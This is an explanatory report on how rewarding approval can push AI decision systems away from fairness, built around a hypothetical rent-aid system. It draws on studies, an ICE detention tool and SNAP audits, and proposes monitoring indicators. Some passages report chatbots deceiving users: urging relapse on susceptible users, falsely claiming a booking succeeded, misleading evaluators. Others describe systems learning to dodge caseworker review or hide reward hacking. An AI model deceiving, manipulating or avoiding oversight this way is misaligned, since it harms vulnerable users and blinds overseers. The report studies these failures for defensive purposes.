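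Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so they could not show a breach of the company's written principle. The user tests could not fill this gap well because they relied on thumbs-up votes, preferences between replies and usage. A model trained partly on thumbs-up votes should do well on such a test whether or not it has become sycophantic. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

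The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback helped reveal the problem as well as cause it, which is a good reason for operators to keep collecting feedback even if they stop training on it.

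The incident is fairly weak evidence that rewarding approval caused the shift. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, and several things changed at once. The company says only that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence because it included a version with no weight on approval. OpenAI has given a credible account of a system departing from a stated principle, but it hasn't shown that the system would have kept to that principle without the approval reward.

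The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. That would give the testers' concerns more weight in a similar case.

### Harm to a small group of users

Even a test for sycophancy can miss harm that affects only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users to see whether it would learn to treat some of them differently.

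In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. Most simulated users rated sensible advice highly, but a susceptible minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model's input included notes on each user's background and character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

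Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the others appropriate advice. In one example, it told a man who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier to take a small hit to get through the week. The covariance theorem would lead us to expect this selective behaviour, because it applies to each user's situation separately. A reply that raises ratings from susceptible users can become more common with them even if most other users would hate it.

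In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously.

In another experiment, both kinds of user sent identical opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation developed, and it often misidentified them. After training, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of conversations with the other users.

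In the rent aid example, an approval reward favours group A because its households answer the survey more often. Removing group membership from the application data might not solve this, because postcode or the language of the form might be almost as good at predicting who answers. The experiment with colours suggests that a system can use any visible detail that predicts ratings.

Averages would also hide the problem. If 2% of users are susceptible and a chatbot harms all of them and nobody else, 98% of conversations look fine. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average, and would find none 13% of the time. Williams and colleagues tested a model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

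The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm to therapy users, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. A model trained without the filter often lied that the booking had succeeded, because users gave low ratings when it admitted the error. With the filter, it stopped lying but unexpectedly began talking users out of booking, which would be harder for a reviewer to catch. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

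Having the model write out its reasoning before replying didn't help much either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. The researchers argue that a very small number would be enough to produce the harm, which is plausible given the result with 2%, but the study didn't confirm this with real users. They found similar harm after training several other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the main model. The results support the conclusion that if a recognisable minority rewards behaviour that harms it, training on ratings can produce that behaviour for that minority alone.

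### A stated objective and group fairness together

Each of these five cases provides only part of the evidence needed to show that rewarding a system for approval made it drift from a stated fairness objective.

| Case | Stated rule or principle | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | None | Richer and poorer players |
| Tessler and colleagues | None | People with majority and minority opinions |
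| El and Zou | Stay faithful to the source | None |
| OpenAI | Avoid sycophancy | None |
| Williams and colleagues | None | Susceptible users and others |

The experiment on susceptible users comes closest, since it measured clear harm and one group suffered far more of it. But no operator had promised those users equal treatment, and they were grouped by how they rated the chatbot. Group B in the rent-aid example instead differs in who gets grants and who answers the survey, and its members don't reward the city for refusing them.

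*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that the usual method of training on preferences combines everyone's feedback into a single reward. If groups want different things, such as short or detailed answers, that reward disadvantages the minority even when each group's preferences are consistent. In a controlled experiment, keeping the groups' preferences separate during training reduced the gaps between the groups. But those groups wanted different things, whereas in rent aid, A and B households want the same thing and there isn't enough of it.

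*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes a method closer to the city's promise. The method trains a reward model to predict preferences accurately while keeping differences between demographic groups within set tolerances. To save computation, it compares every group with one reference group, so ten groups require 9 comparisons instead of 45. These limits apply to the reward model's predictions, so a city that used this method would still have to check who got the grants.

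A gap between groups may also widen during training for reasons that have little to do with approval. *EQPO* (2025) compares a standard training method with a fairer alternative on clinical reasoning tasks. The alternative produced smaller accuracy gaps between groups, and its advantage grew during training. The paper takes this as a sign that standard training increasingly favours majority groups. That may be right, but the advantage would also grow if the alternative became fairer while the standard method stayed the same. If standard training does have this effect, a city could see its gap widen after adding an approval reward and wrongly blame the reward.

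## What happened when a detention tool was edited to reduce overrides

An operator can also reward a tool for agreeing with the operator's staff. In January 2014, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the scoring rules of its Risk Classification Assessment, partly so that supervisors would override it less often. People write the tool's rules, rather than having it learn them from data, so ICE's records show what they changed and sometimes why.

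### What the tool was for

ICE detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. Congress requires detention for some, including people convicted of certain crimes, and ICE can choose whether to detain the others. ICE introduced the tool to base those choices on risk and to make them more consistent across its 24 field offices. It began a pilot in July 2012 and was using the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013.

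Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the scoring rules from documents that ICE released after a lawsuit. The tool scores a person's criminal record to rate the danger they pose to the public. It scores facts such as family ties and past immigration violations to rate the chance that they will abscond. Each rating is low, medium or high, and together they produce one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which leaves the decision open. An officer records whether they agree, then a supervisor makes the final decision and has to explain any override.

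Within a month of the national launch, the tool's recommendations and the supervisors' decisions looked like this:

| | Tool's output | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, bond allowed | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | – |

Supervisors offered bond to far fewer people than the tool recommended, but released more people outright. Many of those releases probably came from cases the tool had left for them to decide. Koulish, in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, studied 592 assessments from Baltimore in spring 2013 and found that supervisors detained only 57% of the people in those undecided cases. They rejected most of the tool's release recommendations, of which there were only about five.

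### The edits of January 2014

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, a procedure that lets officers deport someone without a hearing before a judge. The tool recommended bond for these people, but supervisors detained them without bond. By August, ICE had changed the tool to automatically recommend detention without bond for them. This edit may simply have corrected a mistake, because Koulish notes that Congress requires detention when the department removes people without a judge.

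The next most common reason was a record of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Supervisors overrode the tool in roughly 30% of these cases, again to deny bond. But some offices had a policy of detaining everyone with such a record, while others set bond at $25,000. A tool meant to make decisions consistent can't match every office's policy when those policies conflict, so some of these overrides may have been a sign that it was working.

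ICE instead changed the tool's scoring rules. In a January 2014 memo, headquarters told field offices that the new rules would bring the tool into line with ICE's priorities and with the decisions supervisors were actually making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

Under the old rules, a person with up to 4 points for their criminal record could still get a low danger rating. ICE lowered that limit to 3 and raised most drug possession offences from 2 points to 4. Someone with a single recent possession conviction therefore went from low to medium, as did someone with two recent traffic offences worth 2 points each. Evans and Koulish report that ICE based these changes on supervisors' decisions, not on evidence that people rated low had gone on to commit crimes.

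Some edits made the tool more lenient. Petty theft and illegal re-entry now scored fewer points, and living with immediate family took 3 points off the flight-risk score instead of 1, a reduction that alone could produce a low rating. The tool now recommended release for people who posed little danger and a medium flight risk, where it had previously left the decision open. Editing the tool to match staff decisions therefore made it harsher towards people with criminal records and more lenient towards people with family ties.

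The edits could also remove overrides without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose 100 people each have a low flight risk and one recent drug conviction. Under the old rules, the tool recommends releasing them all, and if supervisors detain 40, ICE records 40 overrides. Under the new rules, the tool leaves all 100 decisions to supervisors. They can detain the same 40 people, but ICE records no overrides, and nobody has to explain the detentions.

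Even before these edits, the tool often gave no advice. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined it as part of a 2015 review, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*. According to HSToday, a security news site, the inspector general found that the tool had made no recommendation in 18.4% of 228,095 decisions up to the end of 2013, and judged it ineffective at determining whom to release. An override rate can't reveal this problem, because staff can't override advice the tool never gave.

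### What the total hid

Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They measured how often officers recorded disagreement with it, which isn't quite an override rate because the supervisor makes the final decision. The table compares version 2.3, which ICE used in the year after the 2012 election, with version 6.3, which it introduced in 2015. "Low-risk" and "high-risk" refer to the danger rating, and the figures leave out medium ratings.

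| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cases (estimate) | 87,000 | 34,000 |
| High-risk cases (estimate) | 37,000 | 65,000 |
| Officers disagreed, low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Officers disagreed, high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Officers disagreed, both together (estimate) | 28% | 8% |

Disagreement appears to have fallen by about 20 percentage points overall, based on estimates worked backwards from the standard errors in Koulish and Calvo's tables. An operator might report this drop as a great success.

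Part of that fall came from a change in the mix of cases. Officers disagreed more often about low-risk cases than about others, and low-risk cases went from about 70% of the total to 34%. If the mix had stayed the same, the combined rate would have fallen only to about 15%. The edits caused some of the change in mix, since the new rules gave fewer people a low rating.

The overall rate also hides a widening gap. Disagreement about high-risk cases almost disappeared, while officers still disputed one in five low-risk cases. The difference between the two rates grew from about 15 points to 19. (The caption to one of Koulish and Calvo's charts pairs the same four rates differently, which gives gaps of 12 and 16 points, but the gap widens either way.)

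Koulish and Calvo interpret the gap as a sign that officers preferred harsher treatment. They estimated how much of the gap the recorded features of the cases and offices could explain. The unexplained part, which they call punitive bias, grew from 4.7 points in version 2.3 to 9.9 in version 6.3. But this part also includes the effect of anything missing from their data, so it doesn't measure officers' attitudes directly.

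Disagreeing with the tool about a low-risk case doesn't necessarily mean opposing release, either. The estimates imply about 28,000 such disagreements under version 2.3, but the inspector general's figures, cited by Koulish, show only 1,558 release recommendations from July 2012 to the end of 2013. Most of the disagreements must have been about something else, such as bond. Supervisors often denied bond that the tool had recommended, so many officers may well have wanted harsher treatment too. But an operator can't establish this without recording whether the officer in each disagreement wanted harsher or more lenient treatment.

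### When overrides changed and the tool didn't

Disagreement also changed while the scoring rules stayed the same. Under version 2.3, it fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, perhaps because officers got used to the tool. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The mix of cases changed during these periods too, so politics may not explain the whole rise.

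A sharper change came after the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who had made restricting immigration central to his campaign, on Monday 26 September 2016. Officers disagreed with the tool in 43.5% of low-risk cases on Tuesday and 53.1% on Wednesday, compared with an average of 26% over a 44-day period that included those days.

With about 115 low-risk cases a day, the margin of error on a single day's rate is around 9 points, so Wednesday's figure is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain. Koulish and Calvo's statistical model of the same 44 days gives an average of 7.4% for low-risk cases instead of 26%, and they don't explain the difference. In the model, the endorsement widened the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases by an estimated 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5.

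If an operator had trained a system on that week's overrides, the system would have learned to match the officers' mood. The same recommendation for the same person could have scored well on Monday and badly on Wednesday.

### Which edits overrides can explain

ICE's wish to reduce overrides explains only some of the changes to the tool.

| Date | Change | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No bond in expedited removal cases | Overrides, and possibly the law |
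| January 2014 | More weight on criminal records and family ties | Overrides, and ICE's priorities |
| February 2015 | Flight risk depends mainly on date of entry; no more bond recommendations | New enforcement priorities |
| February 2015 | Most traffic offences score nothing | A more realistic measure of danger |
| June 2017 | No more release recommendations | Policy of the new administration |

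Researchers disagree about the reason for the 2015 edits. Koulish and Calvo see them as a further concession to officers. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, attribute them to the enforcement priorities that the Obama administration announced in November 2014. The scoring rules support the second explanation. They gave 14 points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, a cut-off date taken from those priorities. Nine points were enough for a high flight-risk rating.

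The cause of the 2017 edit is harder to establish. Koulish and Evans studied ICE's New York office and found that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February, just after Trump took office. In June, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. Koulish and Evans argue that the officers' disagreement led to the edit, but the new administration's policy could have caused both. After the edit, there were no release recommendations for officers to override.

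The January 2014 edit is therefore the clearest evidence that ICE changed the tool to reduce overrides. It's less clear that the edit moved the tool away from its stated objective. ICE told the public that the tool would base detention on risk, but according to a 2012 guide for staff, it was also meant to support enforcement priorities. ICE had never committed to a measurable standard that could settle which purpose came first.

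There is also no evidence that the original scores measured risk well. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, and received none. Without knowing who absconded or committed crimes after release, nobody can say whether the 2014 edits made the scores less accurate, or by how much. Evans and Koulish have a stronger case against the 2015 edits, because arriving after a particular date doesn't in itself make someone likely to abscond.

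### How a learning system could come to avoid review

ICE's staff had to edit the tool by hand, but a system penalized for every override could learn to copy its staff's biases. It could also avoid the penalty by making no recommendation.

Suppose that caseworkers review the rent-aid system's recommendations, which are 3,200 grants for group A and 800 for group B, all to households in need. The caseworkers wrongly reject 10% of the grants in A and 40% in B. The system earns 1 point for a correct recommendation that caseworkers accept, loses $k$ points for an override, and earns nothing if it leaves the case open. If caseworkers reject a share $q$ of its recommendations, each one earns on average

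$$(1-q) - kq.$$

With $k = 2$, recommending a grant earns 0.7 points in A and −0.2 in B. The system scores highest if it keeps recommending grants in A and leaves B's cases open. The override rate then falls from 16% to 10%, even if caseworkers keep refusing the same B households.

Penalizing a system when a caseworker rejects its recommendation can also encourage it to bypass review. Suppose the city lets the system approve clear cases without a caseworker, and the system decides which cases are clear. Granting one application has a 60% chance of being right, which earns 1 point, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which loses 1 point. Approving it directly earns 0.2 points on average. Sending it to a caseworker who always judges correctly earns 0.6, because the caseworker stops the grant if it is wrong. But if the system loses $c$ points for each rejection, review earns only $0.6 - 0.4c$.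 Once $c$ is greater than 1, the system earns more by calling the case clear.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed this choice without the penalty in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, or wait and give a person the chance to switch it off. If $u$ is the value of the action to that person, waiting improves the expected result by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0),$$

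provided that the person always judges correctly. This is 0.4 in the rent-aid example, and it can never be negative. It falls to zero if the robot is already certain whether the action is good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting. A system therefore has a reason to accept review only if it is uncertain about what people want and the reviewer is likely enough to know better.

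Overrides can distort learning even without a penalty. If a rejected grant earns nothing, recommendations earn an average of 0.9 points in A and 0.6 in B, so a system with a limited number of recommendations would favour A. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that avoid this distortion, so that a system would learn what is best if nobody interrupts it and would neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

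Research has shown that under certain conditions Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, does not learn to avoid interruptions. It values an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow, even if an interruption makes the system do something else. But this doesn't help if the operator subtracts points for overrides, because the penalty is then part of the score the system learns to maximise, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it.

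The city can remove the incentive by scoring each recommendation on whether independent reviewers think it was correct, regardless of what the caseworker did. A correct grant would then earn 1 point in either group. The city would need separate cases for these reviews, because it can't use its audit sample for training. The city, not the system, should also choose which cases go to caseworkers, so that the system can't raise its score by labeling a doubtful case clear.

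To find mistakes, the city could still send every override to the independent reviewers, along with a random sample of recommendations that caseworkers accepted, so that the system doesn't learn only from disputed cases. But requiring caseworkers to explain their overrides doesn't ensure that the explanations are useful. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a later audit of ICE's decisions to release people against the tool's advice in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Staff had not adequately justified the decision in 190 of the 266 cases sampled.

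## Choosing indicators that separate approval from fairness

Override rates and measured approval can both improve for reasons unrelated to fairness. An operator can rule out some of these reasons by comparing several indicators that would change in different ways if rewarding approval were making the system less fair.

### The fairness gap against measured approval

The basic indicator is a plot with one point per month, with measured approval on the horizontal axis and the gap in missed-need rates on the vertical one. The gap comes from the audit sample. Suppose reviewers find that a share $s$ of a group's refused households were in need. If the city refused $R$ households in that group and gave $G$ grants to households in need, the group's missed-need rate is

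$$\frac{sR}{sR + G}.$$

For group B at launch, one sixth of 1,200 refusals is 200 households, and 200 out of 1,000 is 20%. As grants move from B to A, the points on the plot would be:

| Grants moved per month | Measured approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | 0 points |
| 25 | 78.3% | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 79.1% | 12.5 points |
| 300 | 81.2% | 37.5 points |

Approval-driven drift moves the plotted points up and to the right, and here the gap widens by about 12 points for each extra point of approval. Other events could produce the same pattern. For example, a factory closure might push more B households into need in the same months that faster payments raised approval. The reference version, run on the same applications, would then show much the same gap.

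A system could keep the gap at zero and still be unfair, for instance by refusing the most desperate families in both groups equally often.

The city should watch the size of the gap between approval and fairness rather than their correlation, because an alarm that waits for the correlation to turn negative would often come too late. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as what happens when a measure correlates with the true goal under the system's starting behaviour, yet optimising it leaves the goal worse off than before. This definition requires a correlation at launch, so finding one does not rule out reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained systems on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. The correlation between the flawed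 reward and the true goal weakened with training but usually stayed positive, even where the system was doing worse on the goal.

Working out when drift began is harder than noticing it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on a quality score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first training step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the average difference between the full reward and the quality score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the irrelevant feature.

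They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds. In one run the dates fell between steps 91 and 95, but in another, where the change was gradual, they ranged from steps 301 to 443. A city whose gap grows slowly should report a range of months.

### Approval by group, corrected for non-response

The city knows each applicant's group and whether they got a grant, so it can weight the survey answers to match everyone who applied. In the survey example, each answer from A represents 2.5 households in need and each answer from B represents 10. Those weights remove the apparent rise in approval when grants move to A. If the gap between the weighted and unweighted figures grows while approval in B falls, that suggests the system is favouring the people who answer the survey.

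Weighting by group alone may not be enough. Suppose that after the move, 15% of B households with a grant answer, but only 5% of those refused one. The city gets 75 answers from households with a grant and 25 from refused households, so approval in B appears to be 75% when it is really 60%. Weighting by both group and decision gives the right figure here, but not if the angriest refused households are the least likely to answer, so the city should also phone a random sample of those who didn't reply.

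Approval in B can also fall because of a badly translated form or late payments. And a kinder refusal letter might keep approval high without getting any household in B a grant.

### Approval before and after the consequences

People usually rate a decision before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) reports that feedback given at the end of a conversation with an AI adviser often misrepresents how much the advice helped, and that training on that feedback makes the system less aligned with what people want. The paper proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they rate the advice.

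A city could ask the same households whether they approve of the system straight after the decision and again six months later, then compare the change by group and by decision. If an approval reward is causing harm, early approval should rise with each new version of the system while later approval stays flat or falls. A letter that wrongly encourages refused households to expect a grant next month would have this effect.

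Later ratings don't catch everything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to real chatbot conversations that might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when the chatbot had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but stayed above average when it had distorted their beliefs about reality. People who never discover that they have been misled have no reason to complain. A family that believes a false reason for its refusal may still approve of the decision six months later.

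Later approval also depends on rents, jobs and help from other agencies. The worst problem is probably that families who lose their homes are the hardest to reach. If they drop out of the follow-up survey, later approval will look better than it is.

### Informed reviewers and the public

The city asks two groups of people to rate the same random sample of decisions. One group sees only the letter, as most applicants would, and the other sees the full file and the missed-need rates. If approval rises in the first group but not the second from one version of the system to the next, the system or its letters have probably become more persuasive without the decisions improving.

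OpenAI had a warning of this kind in April 2025, when expert testers had doubts about an update that ordinary users liked. But experts and the public can disagree because their values differ, and then their disagreement is weak evidence about the system. A cleaner test is to recruit residents and randomly choose who sees the extra information.

Extra information helps only if it comes from outside the system. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after training on a reward meant to predict human approval. Approval rose by 6 to 14.3%, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

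| Share of judgements that were wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

A reviewer who reads only the system's summary of an application could be misled in the same way, so the file should contain payslips and the lease. Reviewers may also share the caseworkers' prejudices, and then both sets of ratings could be high while B households in need go without help.

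### Overrides by direction and group

The city needs four override rates instead of one. It should measure how often caseworkers change a recommended grant to a refusal and how often they change a recommended refusal to a grant, separately for A and B. It should also report how many recommendations each rate is based on and how many cases the system left open.

The counts matter because a system rewarded for approval can lower the overall rejection rate without changing the rate in either group. Suppose again that caseworkers reject 10% of recommended grants in A and 40% in B. At launch, the system recommends 3,200 grants in A and 800 in B, and caseworkers reject 320 in each group, or 16% of the 4,000. If the system moves 300 recommended grants from B to A, caseworkers reject 350 in A and 200 in B, or 13.8% of the 4,000. The rate in each group stays the same, so the drift shows only in the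 fall from 800 recommended grants for B to 500.

New staff, heavier caseloads or a change in the political mood can shift any of these figures. Officers' disagreement with the detention tool fell overall, while the gap in disagreement between low-risk and high-risk cases grew. The main weakness of override rates is that caseworkers and the system can share a bias. If both are too quick to refuse B households, the rates can all be low and equal.

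### Paired test cases

Surveys and overrides depend on what people notice, but an operator can also test the system directly. In a paired test, the city copies a real application, changes only the group and compares the two decisions. The number of grants is fixed, so a score alone doesn't show whether a household would get one. The city should therefore put each version of the application in turn into the full month's list. The indicator is the number of pairs in which only the A version gets a grant, minus the number in which only the B version does. Drift would make this number grow when the city reruns the same pairs on later versions of the system.

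A system that never receives the applicant's group will always pass this test. It could still move 300 grants to A by giving more weight to long tenancies, if A households tend to have them. The city also needs pairs that vary details linked to group, such as postcode or the language of the form. These are harder to interpret, because a different postcode may mean a higher rent and so a real difference in need.

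For an approval reward, the most revealing pairs may instead differ in details that predict who answers the survey, much as the model that Williams and colleagues trained used details that predicted ratings. A household's preference for email or post, for example, may predict whether it responds but is irrelevant to its need for money. If switching that field changes decisions, and didn't at launch, the approval reward is a likely cause.

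### Disagreement with the reference version

The city can run the live system and the reference version on the same applications and count the decisions that differ. If 300 grants have moved from B households to A households, the decisions differ for 600 of 10,000 households. Only 50 differences are enough to breach the objective. But the live system could also move 300 grants among A households, which would produce 600 differences without changing the gap. So the city has to split the count by group and by whether households gained or lost a grant.

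Pan and colleagues tested a version of this indicator outside language models. In one of their traffic simulations, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the models were rewarded for average speed. Smaller models let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, but larger models stopped them on the ramp. This sped up the more numerous cars already on the highway and left the ramp cars stuck. An approval reward that favours a majority could similarly disadvantage group B.

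The researchers then measured how far each system's actions differed from those of a trusted one, and tested whether the bad systems differed more. A detector that guessed at random would rank a bad system above an acceptable one 50% of the time. On the merging task, two detectors that used the average difference scored 53% and 55%, and one that used the range of differences scored 71%. Across five tasks, scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 systems, but they suggest that a single distance measure is a poor way to detect bad systems, probably because it measures how much a system has changed and not whether the change is bad.

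In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied, behaviour changed suddenly as models got larger, so earlier trends would have given little warning. A city should rerun the comparison after every update, however small.

The city also has to compare each update with the launch version. Ten updates that each move 10 grants would look minor if the city compared each one with the version before it, but together they produce a gap of 12.5 points. New rent levels or eligibility rules can cause harmless disagreements between the current and launch versions. Perfect agreement proves only that the system is as fair as it was at launch.

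### Explanations that change while decisions don't

If trust rises after the city rewrites its letters, that doesn't show whether who gets grants has changed. To check, the city can run each version of the system on a fixed set of past applications and record its decisions and stated reasons. If the reasons change but the decisions don't, that is a warning sign, especially if trust rises at the same time. The cause may be innocent, such as a new legal requirement or an effort to write more plainly.

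*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily an explanation can make an unfair system look better. Its method lists many short sets of rules that closely match the system's decisions, then searches for ones that look fairer than the system itself. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such rules can also justify decisions that weren't used to build them, and can even fit other models. Checking an explanation against new cases is therefore not enough to show that it is misleading.

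The 2021 paper suggests measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that match the system closely. If some look fair and others very unfair, a close match alone is no reason to believe a fair-looking one. There is a simpler test for individual letters. If a letter gives a short tenancy as the reason for refusal, the city can lengthen the tenancy in the application and run it again. A second refusal suggests that the letter left something out.

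A system can pass all of these checks by giving honest reasons for unfair decisions, so this indicator can show that a rise in trust is misleading but not that a system is fair.

### Harm concentrated in a few households

Equal rates for A and B can hide severe treatment of a small group within one of them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 B households in need submit paper applications, and the system refuses all of them, along with 100 of the other 900. The missed-need rate in B is still 20%, the same as in A, so the city is still keeping its promise.

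Reviewers can look for this by recording details such as the form, language and type of tenancy for every refused household they find to be in need. They can also count how often the same household is wrongly refused more than once. If each household in need had an independent 20% chance of refusal every month, only 0.8% would be refused three months running. With the paper applicants in B, the figure is about 10%.

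Some repeated refusals are normal, because a system given the same file twice will usually make the same decision. The city should therefore compare the figure with the reference version's. If repeated refusals have grown since launch among people who seldom answer the survey, an approval reward is a likely cause. But if the city checks enough categories, one will look bad by chance, so it should recheck that category on new cases. The system can also harm people who share a trait that nobody recorded.

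### Why the checks must stay out of the reward

An indicator is a useful check because nothing has pushed the system to score well on it. Once the indicator becomes part of the reward, training favours anything that improves the score, including changes that exploit the indicator's weaknesses. For example, rewarding the system for disagreeing less often with the reference version could teach it to stop making harmless changes within A so that it can make harmful ones in B without raising the number of disagreements.

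Adding a fairness measure to the reward may still be a good idea, but the city then needs a different measure to find out whether it worked. Pan and colleagues warn that a system will be optimised against any detector included in its training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly says that the value of a detection signal depends on whether it is used in training, as a fixed filter or in a later investigation. For language models, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) notes a further risk, that intervening during training gives a model an incentive to disguise its reward hacking.

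The audit sample needs the most protection because the other indicators are substitutes for it. If the city trains on audited cases, the system may learn the right answers for those cases without treating similar unaudited ones any better. Using audit results to choose between versions can also make the system look fairer than it is. Suppose the city builds 20 versions, all with a true gap of 5 points, and measures each on a separate audit sample with a standard error of 3 points. Each version has a 25% chance of appearing to meet the 3-point limit, so the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the city launches that version, it needs a new sample to estimate the true gap.

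People can corrupt an audit sample too, and the best evidence of this comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a US food aid program. States run SNAP and review a random sample of their own cases, and federal staff recheck some of them. States with low or much improved error rates earned bonuses, and states with high rates risked penalties. *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, examined eight states.

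Seven of the states had hired consultants to bring their error rates down. The consultants trained reviewers to look for ways to make an error disappear, such as asking for extra payslips until the average income came out right, but did little to prevent mistakes by the staff who decided on benefits. Reviewers didn't give the same attention to cases that looked correct, so their corrections only lowered the reported error rate. One state sent 53 errors to a committee, which reduced or removed 16 of them and lowered the state's reported rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

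In the seven states, error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the consultant arrived to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The federal agency that runs the program objected that the auditors hadn't documented other possible causes, and the auditors replied that they had found no evidence of any that could explain such sudden falls. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because states probably hired consultants after unusually bad years, but the auditors also had direct evidence of the methods.

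Virginia later admitted to using them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, a consultant trained the state's reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers who objected faced threats and bad performance reviews. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* describes an internal federal investigation that found "biased practices" in 42 of 53 state and territorial agencies.

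The SNAP error rate has another flaw that matters for rent aid. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that the rate leaves out people who were wrongly denied benefits altogether. A state could therefore lower its rate by rejecting difficult applications, including some from people who qualify. A new federal law strengthens this incentive by making states pay part of the cost of benefits according to their error rates.

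In rent aid, the city can prevent most of this by having an outside body draw the sample, including refusals, before anyone reviews a case. Reviewers should investigate every case equally thoroughly, and their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the result. If they can't complete a case, they should report it as incomplete and not replace it. A second reviewer should recheck some cases, including those the first reviewer found correct, without knowing the first verdict.

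### Detectors built for language models

Researchers have recently tested many ways to detect reward hacking automatically, almost all of them for language models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from 11 public datasets and asked six language models to identify the reward hacking. Given one example of reward hacking and one clean example, the best model ranked the reward hacking as more suspicious about 96% of the time. Four of the models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks in which the system used tools. The weakest flagged 35% of the clean examples.

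Those results provide little evidence about approval-seeking, because the collection covers sycophancy only in multiple-choice questions and the main test used free-form answers. A detector that is excellent at catching a program that rewrites its own tests may be poor at detecting flattery.

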